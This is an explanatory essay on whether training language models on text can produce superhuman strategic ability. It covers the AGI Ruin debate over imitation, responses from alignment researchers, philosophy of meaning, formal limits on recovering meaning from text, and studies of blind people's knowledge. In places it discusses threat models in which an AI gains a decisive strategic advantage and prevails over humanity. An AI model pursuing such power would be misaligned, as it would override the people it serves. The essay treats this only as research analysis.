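# Can Training on Text Produce Superhuman Strategic Capability, and How Much Human Understanding Does Text Contain?

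## The question, and the argument that words only trace thought

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text before it. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini began by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, such as books, news reports, scientific papers, forum threads and computer code. This writing leaves out most of what people saw and did, and much of what they thought while writing it. How much human understanding a system can recover from it is an open question, as is whether a system that starts from it can become better than the people who wrote it. The answers matter most for strategy, the skill of choosing actions that achieve distant goals against opponents who also plan, because some researchers fear that an AI system with enough of that skill could prevail over humanity.

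In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that imitating the written record would probably not be enough to produce a powerful AI system. The argument is number 32 in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would kill everyone. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), by a writer who signs as lc, goes through the list point by point. Much of the disagreement over number 32 is about how a given model learned.

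### Three kinds of training

Text prediction, which engineers also call pretraining, comes first. A program cuts text into tokens, each a short word or a fragment of a longer one. The model reads a run of tokens and puts out a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

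Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base two, the loss on a token is 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of one half and about 6.6 bits if the model gave it one in a hundred. After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent shifts the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. The model writes by picking a token according to its probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating.

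This procedure needs no human labels, because the text itself provides the correct answer for every token. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people write each continuation. Suppose four in ten writers make a certain mistake at a certain point, and nothing earlier in the text indicates whether this writer will make it. The best prediction then gives the mistake a probability of 40%.

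In outcome training, by contrast, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and a check such as a test, a proof checker or a game result decides whether they succeeded. Given a mathematics problem x, the model might write several dozen solutions. A program compares each final answer with the known one, and the training step makes the tokens of the successful solutions more probable and those of the failures less probable. In its simplest form, the change to the weights follows R · ∇ log p(y | x), where y is an attempt and R is its reward. The attempt y can be something no person has ever written. But R is a single grade for an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long, and a model that never succeeds has no successful attempts to reinforce. This is why companies start from a model that text prediction has already made competent.

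In an interview quoted by a commenter under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that companies began outcome training with mathematics competitions, moved on to code, and are now adding many other tasks. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the International AI Safety Report, capability improvements now come increasingly from refinement after the initial training on datasets.

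Images, tools and human ratings form a third group, mainly because each adds something other than written text or checked success. For images, part of the network turns a picture into numbers that the rest can process alongside tokens, and the model learns to predict the words that go with the picture. With tools, the model writes a search query or a piece of code, a program runs it, and the result returns as new input, which may be a fact that no one has written down. For ratings, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second network learns to predict their marks, and its predictions then serve as the reward. These ratings record which answers people approve of, which can include false ones.

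| Training | What the model learns from | What counts as success | What a strong result reveals about text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | Human writing | High probability for the actual next token | How much a system can get from the written record |
| Outcome training | The model's own attempts | A check reports that the attempt worked | Little directly; writing may have supplied only the starting point |
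| Images, tools, human ratings | Pictures, program output, people's judgements | Depends on the input or the rater | Little, unless someone repeats the test without the addition |

Leading models of 2026 have had all three, so their remarkable successes are weak evidence about what text contains. The clean evidence comes from models trained only on text.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Number 32 is a single dense paragraph. Taken apart, it has these steps:

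1. Human thinking shows only part of its outer surface, and even that part is only partly intelligible. Words trace thoughts without being them.
2. The processes underneath are not open to copying, and nobody can put them into a dataset.
3. A powerful system needs what those processes do. (Yudkowsky leaves this unsaid, but the conclusion depends on it.)
4. Training a powerful system entirely by imitation of words, or of anything else that people can read, is therefore hard and probably impossible.
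5. There is one exception. The system might be powerful enough to contain inner intelligences that work the humans out. It then no longer functions as imitated human thought.

Yudkowsky was arguing against a plan for safety, not predicting that language models will stay weak. The first item on the same list is that human ability sets no upper limit on AGI. Some researchers hoped to build strong AI out of copied human thinking, so that it would stay within the range of human behaviour. A commenter under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* recalls that people discussed such human imitators more in those years than they do now. Yudkowsky argues that a system that only imitates humans will be too weak to matter, and that any system strong enough to matter will be doing something other than imitation somewhere inside.

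He had put a similar dilemma to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano some years before, about a proposal to build a capable system from many imitated people. As a reader who signs as Eli summarised it, exact imitations would need enormous computing power and would have to be superintelligent already, since copying a person exactly is about as hard as any task in AI. Inexact ones would be either unintelligent or unsafe. The 2022 version adds a reason to expect inexact copies to fall short, which is that the data contains people's words but not the thinking that produced them.

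The exception matters more to the argument than its place at the end suggests. A system trained to predict what a chess commentator writes next will do better if it can tell which move is good, and a system that can do this has learned some chess as well as some commentary. Whether this makes it an "inner intelligence" is partly a matter of definition. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky's later essay arguing that predicting text is harder than writing it, drew a useful distinction between two ways a model might work. It might do its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or it might do that thinking by predicting what a human would say. Given a physics question, the first kind of model works out the physics and uses the result to predict the next sentence. The second estimates what a physicist would write, and any physics it can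 offer comes through that estimate. Only the first fits Yudkowsky's exception. The loss does not determine which of the two a network will learn, because both can produce the same probabilities.

The premise that words expose only part of thought is hard to deny. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay about communication rather than training, makes the same point with a term from statistics, saying that text does not "screen off" thought. This means that a reader who has the text would often still gain something from knowing the mind behind it. In symbols, if X is a text and Z is the reasoning that led to it, then H(Z | X) > 0, meaning that some uncertainty about the reasoning remains after reading the text.

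The conclusion that "nobody can put them into a dataset" is true in that nobody can record the hidden processes directly, but it may still be possible to infer them from the data. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier calculated the position of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, before anyone had identified Neptune as a planet. A language model is likewise trained on the writing of a great many people whose minds have much in common, and it would need to reconstruct their general ways of reasoning more than the particular thoughts behind any one page. However, if two ways of thinking lead to exactly the same writing in every situation the data covers, no amount of that data can distinguish them. They would differ only in situations that nobody wrote about, such as the use of a strategy that no human has tried.

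Connor Blake raised the practical side of this on an online forum. Yudkowsky had written that GPT-4 is trained to model the thoughts behind a person's text, which he described as their shadow. Blake asked how anyone knows that the text contains enough to reconstruct those thoughts, given that people make mistakes, understand most situations incompletely and write in imprecise language. This is a fair question, because a training objective determines only which predictions would score best. Only experiments can show whether a real network trained on finite data comes close to those predictions.

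### The first replies

Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, answered two weeks later. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he called the view that powerful systems cannot come from imitating human thoughts "fairly plausible" but "not at all obvious". He also pointed out that Yudkowsky's two options, copying individual steps of reasoning and rewarding only final results, leave out many methods in between. For example, people can grade the steps a model proposes without having written such steps themselves.

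Christiano also thought that the previous five years of language modelling had changed the odds that training AI to imitate human thought would be economically competitive by the time AI transforms the world. He put those odds at potentially "something more like a 50-50 chance". This is an estimate of competitiveness, not of the chance that text alone yields a superhuman system. He added that his main hopes for alignment did not depend on this estimate.

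Elsewhere in the same essay he made a point that may be more damaging. AI systems could learn much of how to think by predicting humans even if language is a uselessly shallow shadow of human thought, because the feedback loops are extremely short, with a correction after every token. On this view, text need not contain the thinking, as long as thinking helps to predict it. That undercuts the inference that a system trained on thin data will be weak. It is less of an objection to Yudkowsky's exception, which allows for strong systems whose thinking is their own.

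Later that summer, eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, anonymously gave their opinions on the whole list. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) places number 32 among the items that most divided the team. In the two written comments on the item, one member mostly agreed but found it misleading, because typical plans do not assume that the AI is "imitating human thought", and another called it unclear and said that a lot depends on particular definitions.

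Eight people at one laboratory are a small sample, and the wording may have affected their answers. Some of them read only short summaries. According to the summary of number 32, imitating human writing can become powerful enough only if it gives rise to an intelligence inside the system that is not itself imitating anyone. That is firmer than Yudkowsky's "probably" and leaves out his reasons. The team also noted the general problem that people often agreed with a statement but disagreed about how much it added to the risk. The survey's organiser later guessed that opinion had stayed much the same or moved somewhat towards disagreement, but had not repeated the survey. The organiser also remarked that the best language models of that time seemed surprisingly non-consequentialist for their level of ability, meaning that they did not seem to choose their outputs for their effects. If so, they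 had become capable without much sign of an inner planner, but this does not tell us much about later models that had heavy outcome training.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, reached a conclusion close to Yudkowsky's by a different argument. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) argues that pure imitation is wasteful. Cross-entropy doesn't distinguish the features of human writing that matter from those that don't, so British or American spelling counts for as much as whether the answer is right, and a model can score better by giving a wrong answer where people tend to give one. An agent optimized directly for the task would succeed with far fewer resources. Kosoy wrote that adding reinforcement learning to imitation can close the gap, but that the result is "no longer a simulation of humans". Her objection would stand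 even if text contained every thought its authors had. It is therefore an objection about efficiency, which enough data and computing power might overcome, though they could not supply information that is absent from text.

The matter is still unsettled. When lc reviewed this part of the list in April 2026, he left readers to decide whether Yudkowsky should lose credit for it, given the models of the day. Commenters replied that those models are not trained purely to imitate. They are right, and because the models have also had years of training on outcomes, they neither refute nor confirm a claim about training "entirely" on imitation. Christiano does rather well by comparison. He expected early transformative systems to learn from smaller tasks with short feedback loops and then combine what they had learned, and lc judges that this describes training in 2026.

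### Four claims that come apart

Arguments about language models and superhuman strategy often slide between claims of very different strength:

1. Text carries the information that a system would need.
2. A training process can recover the reasoning behind the text.
3. The resulting system can surpass the people who wrote it.
4. Its superiority extends to strategy, and far enough to give it a decisive advantage, a lead in power so large that its holder could control the future against all opposition.

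Information can be present but too hard to extract. The product of two prime numbers, each several hundred digits long, completely determines those primes, yet no known method lets ordinary computers find them in a reasonable time. Some text might be like this. A general's dispatches could be consistent with only one plan of campaign, and there could still be no feasible way to work out the plan from them.

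A model can recover someone's reasoning without improving on it. Suppose a model predicts a mediocre chess player perfectly because it has reconstructed how that player sees the board, including which threats the player misses. If it chooses its own moves by predicting the player's, it will make the same mistakes. It might have the ability to play better, but something would have to elicit that ability, and training on text prediction doesn't reward using it when the next move in the record is a blunder.

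An AI system can be superhuman at one task, meaning better than the best human, without improving at anything else, and no one expects a chess program to take over a country. *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* (2026) lists chess, Go, StarCraft and weather forecasting among the tasks at which AI systems outdid the best people as of February 2026. Even people who follow the subject closely disagree about how far skill spreads from one domain to others. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, lc maintains that a skill improves much faster than the rest when companies spend more on training it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, answered in the comments that models trained to be good software engineers also become good lawyers, and that specialised training takes a model only slightly beyond the general frontier. Amodei, in the interview quoted there, expects broad outcome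 training to generalise as broad text prediction did. Another participant said this is hard to judge without numbers, which the companies presumably have.

If a system learns only from text prediction, each of the four claims largely depends on the ones before it, so the failure of an early claim would weaken all the later ones. Other kinds of training make the claims less dependent on one another. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, without learning from any human games, so a system can surpass people in a domain without recovering any of their reasoning. AI systems could also have great influence without understanding more deeply than people do. Christiano expected them to transform the world through speed and low cost while they were "still subhuman in many important ways", and many fast, cheap and merely competent planners might be formidable opponents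 even if none was a better strategist than the best human.

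## How much meaning the words alone determine

Text can carry the information a capable system needs only if it also carries the meanings of its own words. Philosophers and computer scientists debated whether text can do this long before language models could write readable text. The sceptics' argument is short, and some of the most useful replies to it are mathematical.

### The dictionary and the octopus

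In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described what he called the symbol grounding problem. Suppose someone who speaks no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry explains characters with more characters, so the learner never finds out which ones refer to a horse or a river. A computer program that rearranges symbols according to their shapes seems to be in the same position. Harnad concluded that at least some symbols need grounding, a connection to things that does not run only through other symbols, and he proposed that the senses provide it.

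In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this worry to language models with a thought experiment. Two people, each alone on an island, talk by telegraph over an undersea cable, which an octopus taps. The octopus has never seen land and knows no English, but it is extremely good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place. It handles small talk well. One day the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with a few sticks. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus cannot help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

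The argument behind the story has these steps:

1. A text-only model receives only form, meaning the marks on the page and their order.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, such as an object, a situation or what a speaker wants to get across.
3. Nobody can learn a relation between two things by observing only one of them.
4. A text-only model therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it has.

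The octopus story is weaker than the argument. The octopus overheard two people chatting, whereas a language model's training text includes field guides and accounts of bear attacks, and a person who had only read about bears could still give decent advice. But adding more text doesn't refute step 3, which would hold for any amount of text, so a critic has to deny one of the premises.

### Conceptual roles and words with a history

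Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill denied step 2 in 2022. On their view, much of a concept's meaning comes from its role, or how it relates to other concepts. Someone who understands "bankruptcy" knows how it bears on debts, courts and creditors, though there is no object to point at. A language model's internal states could be related in similar ways. Researchers have to examine the states to find out whether they are, because the kind of data a model learned from does not determine the answer.

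Relations can determine a great deal. A complete table of the distances between cities fixes the shape of the map, but not which of two mirror images is correct. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment illustrates a similar gap. Twin Earth is just like our planet except that the stuff in its rivers has a different chemical composition, XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both relate "water" to their other concepts in the same way and draw the same conclusions from it, but the word refers to a different substance on each planet.

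Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, object to step 1 instead. Suppose ants crossing some sand happen to leave a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student called Luke sends the same sentence in a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved this. Yet Luke may have learned of Peano from a single mistaken sentence in an article, and he could not tell Peano from Gödel. On the account that Putnam and Saul Kripke developed, Luke's word is connected to Peano by a chain of use that runs back through the article and many earlier speakers. Likewise, most people can talk about elms and beeches without being able to tell them apart, partly because they defer to experts who can.

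The text that a language model learns from also has this kind of history, so it is more than bare form. If the model counts as a member of the community that uses the name "Peano", its word refers to Peano even if it has no experience of him. Mandelkern and Linzen regard membership as the central question and do not claim to have settled it. They also note that Bender and Koller were asking a different question, whether a model can learn the relation between words and things. The beech example shows the difference, since people can use the word "beech" to refer to beeches without being able to pick one out.

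Belonging to a linguistic community may take more than exposure to its words. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Putnam required speakers to have certain intentions, such as the intention to refer to the same kind of stuff as everyone else, and it is controversial whether a model could have them. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack the intentions that meaning requires, so their output has no meaning. "A bat is stuck in the window" may be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and they argue that only the speaker's intention makes it one or the other. Deferring to the wider community would not settle which, since the community uses the word for both. They extend the point to all words, because any string of sounds could have had countless meanings and intentions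 are needed to determine which conventions a speaker is following. They still accept that the output seems meaningful and that readers can get true beliefs and even knowledge from it.

Given this concession, the dispute about reference is separate from the question of what a model can do. A chatbot's instructions for mending a pump can work whether or not its word "pump" refers to pumps. The generals of Earth and Twin Earth could cross their rivers with the same plan. A capable system needs to get enough of the world's structure from text to predict and plan well. Whether text contains that much is a question about information, which leads back to step 3.

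### What assertions reveal

Step 3 is easiest to examine in a programming language, where every expression has a definite value. In a second thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagined a system that reads a great deal of source code but never sees any program's output, and has to work out what the programs do. The code contains some hints. Programmers write tests such as `x = 3; assert x == 3`, and because they expect their tests to pass, the two sides of an assertion are usually equal. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much a perfect learner could infer from such hints.

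In their model, the learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any context, meaning the surrounding code, and an assertion always gives the correct answer. This gives the learner an advantage over someone who only reads code, who cannot choose what programmers wrote. From a finite number of answers, the learner has to build a representation of each expression. A second program then receives two of these representations and a context, and has to decide whether the expressions are equal there without asking any more questions. If it is right for every pair in every context, the learner has emulated the meaning of the language.

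A learner that can ask whether two expressions are equal can work out which expressions share a value, provided each expression has the same value everywhere it can occur. Merrill and colleagues call this condition strong transparency. Arithmetic meets it, since 2 + 6 is 8 in any sum. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks whether each one equals the expression, and stops at the first that does. The search must end because the expression is itself on the list. The position of the match becomes the representation, so "4", "2+2" and "1+3" all receive the same number. The learner can then tell whether any two expressions are equal, but has nothing that connects "4" to four sheep. Piantadosi and Hill could count this as a good part of meaning, though Bender and Koller could not.

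The method fails when an expression's value depends on its context. Consider a family of programming languages, each with its own fixed number M, which may be infinite and which the learner does not know. Programs in these languages define a function, `leq()`, that reports whether a number n written in the program is less than M. For any one n, a single question settles whether `leq()` equals True, but the representation has to work for every n. Suppose the learner has asked about 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000, and been told each time that the two are equal. M may be infinite, in which case they are always equal, or it may be 1,000,001, in which case they stop being equal just after the last number checked. Every finite set of questions leaves a doubt of this kind, so emulation is uncomputable in the sense that no algorithm can emulate all the languages in the family.

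The result requires an unlimited range of contexts and a learner that makes no mistakes. If n could not exceed a million, the learner could find the point where the answer changes in about twenty questions by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues expect natural languages to be harder than code, but they prove nothing about them. The result also applies beyond text, since someone who could run the programs but had no access to M would have the same doubt after any finite number of runs. However, they could also run the next program when it came up. A language model that can use tools has the same advantage, which more text of the same kind would not provide.

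### Logic from the frequency of sentences

Ordinary prose has few formal tests, but people mostly say what they believe and tend not to tell listeners what they already know. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that habits like these would make it possible to infer entailment from the frequencies of sentences. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every possible situation in which x is true. For example, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat".

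They begin with imaginary speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. For these speakers, x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx), which means that saying x and then y is as common as saying x twice. Suppose a third of the speakers believe that John has no cats, a third that he has one and a third that he has two. Suppose also that the only sentences are "none", "at least one" and "at least two". Speakers who believe in two cats have two true sentences and pick each half the time, while everyone else has only one. Two-sentence texts then have these probabilities:

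| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| At least two | At least one | 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12 |
| At least two | At least two | 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12 |
| At least one | At least two | 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12 |
| At least one | At least one | 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12 |

Someone who had never heard of cats could discover by counting that "at least two" entails "at least one", because the top two rows are equal, and that the reverse does not hold, because the bottom two differ.

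Real people do not pick true sentences at random. A more realistic speaker, modelled on the work of the philosopher Paul Grice, weighs how much a sentence would tell the listener against the effort of saying it. For such speakers the test becomes

p(xy) / p(x, end) = p(yy) / p(y, end)

where "end" means that the text stops there. Roughly speaking, x entails y if y adds as little after x as it would after itself. An erratum later weakened this result, because some pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other can also pass the test.

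These proofs undermine step 3 as a general principle. Speakers choose their words partly according to what they observe in the world, so the words are evidence about a relation even though the reader sees only one side of it. Merrill and colleagues also prove the broader result that any relation of meaning can in principle be recovered from text, as long as different possible meanings would lead people to produce some text with different probabilities. However, their proof gives no method for recovering it, and the computation might be infeasible or even impossible.

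The amount of data required is a serious obstacle. Applying the test to four-word sentences by counting would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷, ten million times as many. A language model can do better than counting because it can estimate the probability of sentences that weren't in its training data. In an artificial language with seven possible utterances, a simple model that used three utterances at a time separated entailed from non-entailed pairs better than raw counts did. Merrill and colleagues still doubted that real language models would pass, since the test needs the probability of someone saying the same thing twice in a row, which is so rare that training does little to improve a model's estimate of it.

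Two years later Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on six families of language model. Four had been trained only to predict text, while Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat had been trained further as chatbots. The test detected entailment well above chance on all the broad collections of sentence pairs, but in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicted. Sentences that followed logically from the previous one were more likely than others, not less. Models that were better at predicting text generally gave a clearer result. In Pythia-12b, a text-only model with saved copies from throughout its training, performance on three of the collections rose sharply at around one billion tokens.

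The reversal most likely happened because people repeat themselves more than Grice's ideal speakers would. In books, reviews, news and encyclopedia articles, Merrill and colleagues found that about 0.2% to 1.9% of sentences followed from the five sentences before them, whereas the theory predicts at most about 0.001%. Many of these sentences were repetitions for emphasis, summaries or the conclusions of arguments. Errors in the models' probabilities could also have caused the reversal. In either case, the researchers needed human-labelled examples to find out which way the test worked. Prose evidently contains evidence about logical relations, and models trained on it learn some of this, but interpreting the evidence depends on facts about how people talk.

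### A ceiling on recovering what a speaker meant

A sentence can have a clear meaning in the language and still leave its speaker's intention open. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, published in August 2026, prove a limit on how well anyone can recover that intention from the words. They use three quantities:

- M is the meaning the speaker intends.
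- U is the utterance, the words the speaker produces.
- C is the context, everything else that speaker and listener share, including their surroundings, who they are and what they said earlier.

In an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, a builder shouts "Slab!" to a co-worker. The utterance is one word, its meaning is "bring me the stone slab", and the context is the building site.

The uncertainty about the meaning that remains after hearing the words is the conditional entropy H(M | U). Its unit is the bit, and it is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions a listener would still have to ask. It splits into two parts:

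H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H(M | U, C) is the ambiguity that remains for a listener who is present and knows the context. It is usually small, because people mostly understand each other. I(M; C | U) is the information about the meaning that the context adds to the words, and a listener who has only the words lacks all of it.

Theorem 1 turns this uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. Let |M| be the number of possible meanings and p the probability that a decoder, any procedure for guessing the meaning from the words, is right. Then

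p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(|M| − 1)

where H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The theorem follows from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. It covers every language model, of any size and with any amount of training, because whatever a model computes from an utterance cannot contain more information about the meaning than the utterance did.

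With 9 possible meanings and 1.5 bits of remaining uncertainty, the denominator is log₂ 8 = 3. Since p appears on both sides, the ceiling is the largest value that satisfies the inequality, which is about 0.763, so no decoder can be right more than about 76% of the time. A decoder reaches this ceiling only if one meaning has a probability of about 76% and the other eight share the rest equally, at about 3% each. Under other distributions, even the best possible decoder can fall far below the ceiling. If three meanings have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, the uncertainty is also 1.5 bits, but the best decoder is right only half the time.

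Cheng and Cotterell first checked the bound on six artificial languages with 10 meanings, 10 contexts and 15 utterances. Some utterances named a meaning outright. Others gave no information about the meaning without the context, which worked like the key to a cipher. By changing how often speakers used each kind, the researchers varied the information in the words from zero to about 3.3 bits, enough to identify the meaning. They trained small networks on pairs of utterances and meanings, and the best accuracy stayed below the bound in every language.

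The second test used Mandarin, in which speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious. The task was to identify which of twelve pronouns was intended in each of 904,996 television subtitles, 20.3% of which had dropped the pronoun. Cheng and Cotterell trained a small network to predict the pronoun from the internal activations of six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, three trained only on text and three also trained on images. Copying the pronoun when it was present and guessing "I" when it was not gave an accuracy of 0.85. The models did little better, and none exceeded the calculated ceiling, which the paper gives as 0.93 in one place and 0.94 in another.

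That ceiling may be too low for these models. The paper counts only thirteen forms of utterance, one for each pronoun and one for a missing pronoun, but the models read the whole subtitle, and its other words might reveal who is speaking. The failure of image training to help is still informative. Millions of training pictures do not show who was in the room when an actor spoke a particular line, so grounding during training cannot replace the context of the utterance.

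For meanings that vary continuously, Theorem 2 gives a similar limit on how often a guess can fall within a chosen distance ε of the truth. The test used 38,975 successful rounds of a game in which a speaker sees three colour chips and describes one so that a partner can pick it out. The models had to estimate the colour from the description alone. With ε at 0.2, on a colour space scaled from 0 to 1 in each dimension, the calculated limit was 0.70, and every model scored below it.

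The proof of Theorem 2 has a gap. It divides the space of meanings into regions around points that are at least 2ε apart, and assumes that a guess within ε of the true meaning always falls in the same region. But if two of the points lie at 0 and 2ε on a line, a true meaning at 0.9ε and a guess at 1.1ε are only 0.2ε apart and still fall in different regions. Such cases are rarer in the artificial languages used for this theorem, which place all meanings near the chosen points, but colours are not arranged this way. The figure of 0.70 is consistent with the experiment but is not a guaranteed limit. Theorem 1 does not have this problem.

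### How far the ceiling reaches

Theorem 1 applies to an utterance without its context, which includes any earlier conversation. Language models usually learn from longer documents, which contain some of that context. If D is the earlier part of a document, the relevant uncertainty is H(M | U, D), which is never greater than H(M | U). If the earlier pages reduced the uncertainty in the example with 9 meanings from 1.5 bits to 0.3, the ceiling would rise from 76% to about 97%. Similarly, a reader with the whole script of a television episode could work out many pronouns that are impossible to resolve from a single subtitle. Cheng and Cotterell leave the effect of added context to future work.

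How much context a document supplies depends on who its author was writing for. A builder can shout one word to a co-worker who can see the slab. The author of a textbook on building has to describe the site, because its readers are somewhere else, perhaps decades later. Private messages between colleagues tend to leave out what both already know. The limit on how much meaning a reader can get from the words alone is therefore probably high for textbooks and much lower for the hurried exchanges in which people often make decisions. Those exchanges may matter more for learning strategy.

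The bound also concerns what one speaker meant, and a system can learn facts about the world without being sure what each speaker meant. Suppose 25 people report whether a bridge is still standing, and their wording is vague enough that a reader gets the right answer from each report only 76% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the majority answer is right about 99.8% of the time. If they are not independent, the gain can disappear. For example, everyone who was there may have left out the same fact because it was too obvious to mention, and more reports like these would not supply it.

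A human analyst who has only the words of an intercepted message faces the same limit on how much meaning can be recovered, so the limit does not prevent a model from outdoing people who work from the same text. People who are present do have an advantage. In a negotiation, someone in the room can see who hesitates and who looks at whom. A model with only the transcript lacks that information, however well it reads, though a camera or a fuller description of the scene could supply some of it.

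## What text conveys of the senses and of practical skill

Writers leave out much of what they see and feel, partly because their readers can see and feel too. A text-only model might therefore lack facts about how things look or feel, the experience of seeing or feeling them, or the ability to do something with them. Showing that a model lacks one of these reveals little about the others, and they are not equally important for strategy.

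### Facts, experiences and abilities

In a 1982 thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a scientist called Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television she has learned every physical fact about colour, including what happens in people's brains when they see it. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson argued that she learns something new, what it is like to see red, and that the physical facts are therefore not all the facts. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that she learns no new fact but gains abilities, such as recognising red at a glance or picturing it with her eyes shut. Jackson later gave up his conclusion.

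For language models, how much Mary knew before she left the room matters more than what she gains by leaving, which is the subject of that debate. While still inside, she could say which fruits are red when ripe and what drivers do at a red light.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, was interested in abilities. He wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called such knowledge tacit. People recognise a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how. In an earlier book Polanyi gave the rule that keeps a cyclist upright. In modern notation, a bicycle that leans at an angle θ and moves at speed v stays balanced if it follows a curve of radius

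r = v² / (g tan θ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At half the speed, the same lean requires a turn four times as tight. Hardly any cyclists know this, and it would not help a beginner, who has no time to do the calculation before falling over.

Strategy depends mostly on facts. Someone planning a winter campaign has to know how much soldiers slow down in snow and how cold affects their morale, but does not have to feel cold. Experience matters to a planner only where it helps to predict what people will do, and facts are often enough for that. A person who has never had a toothache can still know that it sends people to the dentist. A planner can also leave most practical skills to others. A general needs to know how far a helicopter can go with a full load, but can order a pilot to fly it.

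However, the ability to choose well may also be partly tacit. Experienced commanders and poker players often sense that something is wrong before they can say what it is. Strategy depends far more on this kind of judgement than on physical skills such as riding a bicycle, so it matters whether a model can learn such judgement from text.

### What people blind from birth know

People blind from birth learn about colour largely from what others say. They are the nearest human equivalent to a text-only model, though they also have touch, hearing and a body. John Locke believed in the seventeenth century that no amount of explanation could make a blind person understand colour.

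*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 people blind from birth with two sighted groups, 20 people in the laboratory and 35 online. In one task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles of similar ones, separately for shape, skin texture and colour. For each of the 435 possible pairs of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that put both in the same pile. They then calculated the rank correlation between the blind group's shares and those of the sighted laboratory group. A correlation of 1 would mean that both groups ranked the pairs in the same order of similarity, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated.

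| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | How easily sighted people put it into words (higher is easier) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, even though sighted people describe it briefly and in much the same words. They should have done best on it if they learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Anyone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings. Colour is harder to infer, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white without being close relatives.

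The mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked whether a parrot, an ostrich or a giraffe differed most in shape from the other two, 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Among sighted participants, 65% chose the parrot, presumably because the other two have long necks and legs.

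Animals may be an unusually hard case. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that blind and sighted people share substantial knowledge of objects and animals, but that the details differ most for animals. People can also know a colour without using it. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants in an earlier study could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting these foods.

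Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, asked how much visual knowledge is available from word statistics. They used simple models that learn to predict which words occur near one another. These models represent each word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The similarities between animal names correlated with people's judgements of shape, texture and colour, though the models captured much less about colour than about shape. For verbs such as "twinkle" and "sparkle", the models' similarities had a correlation of 0.63 with blind people's judgements and 0.59 with sighted people's, whereas the two groups' judgements had a correlation of 0.90 with each other.

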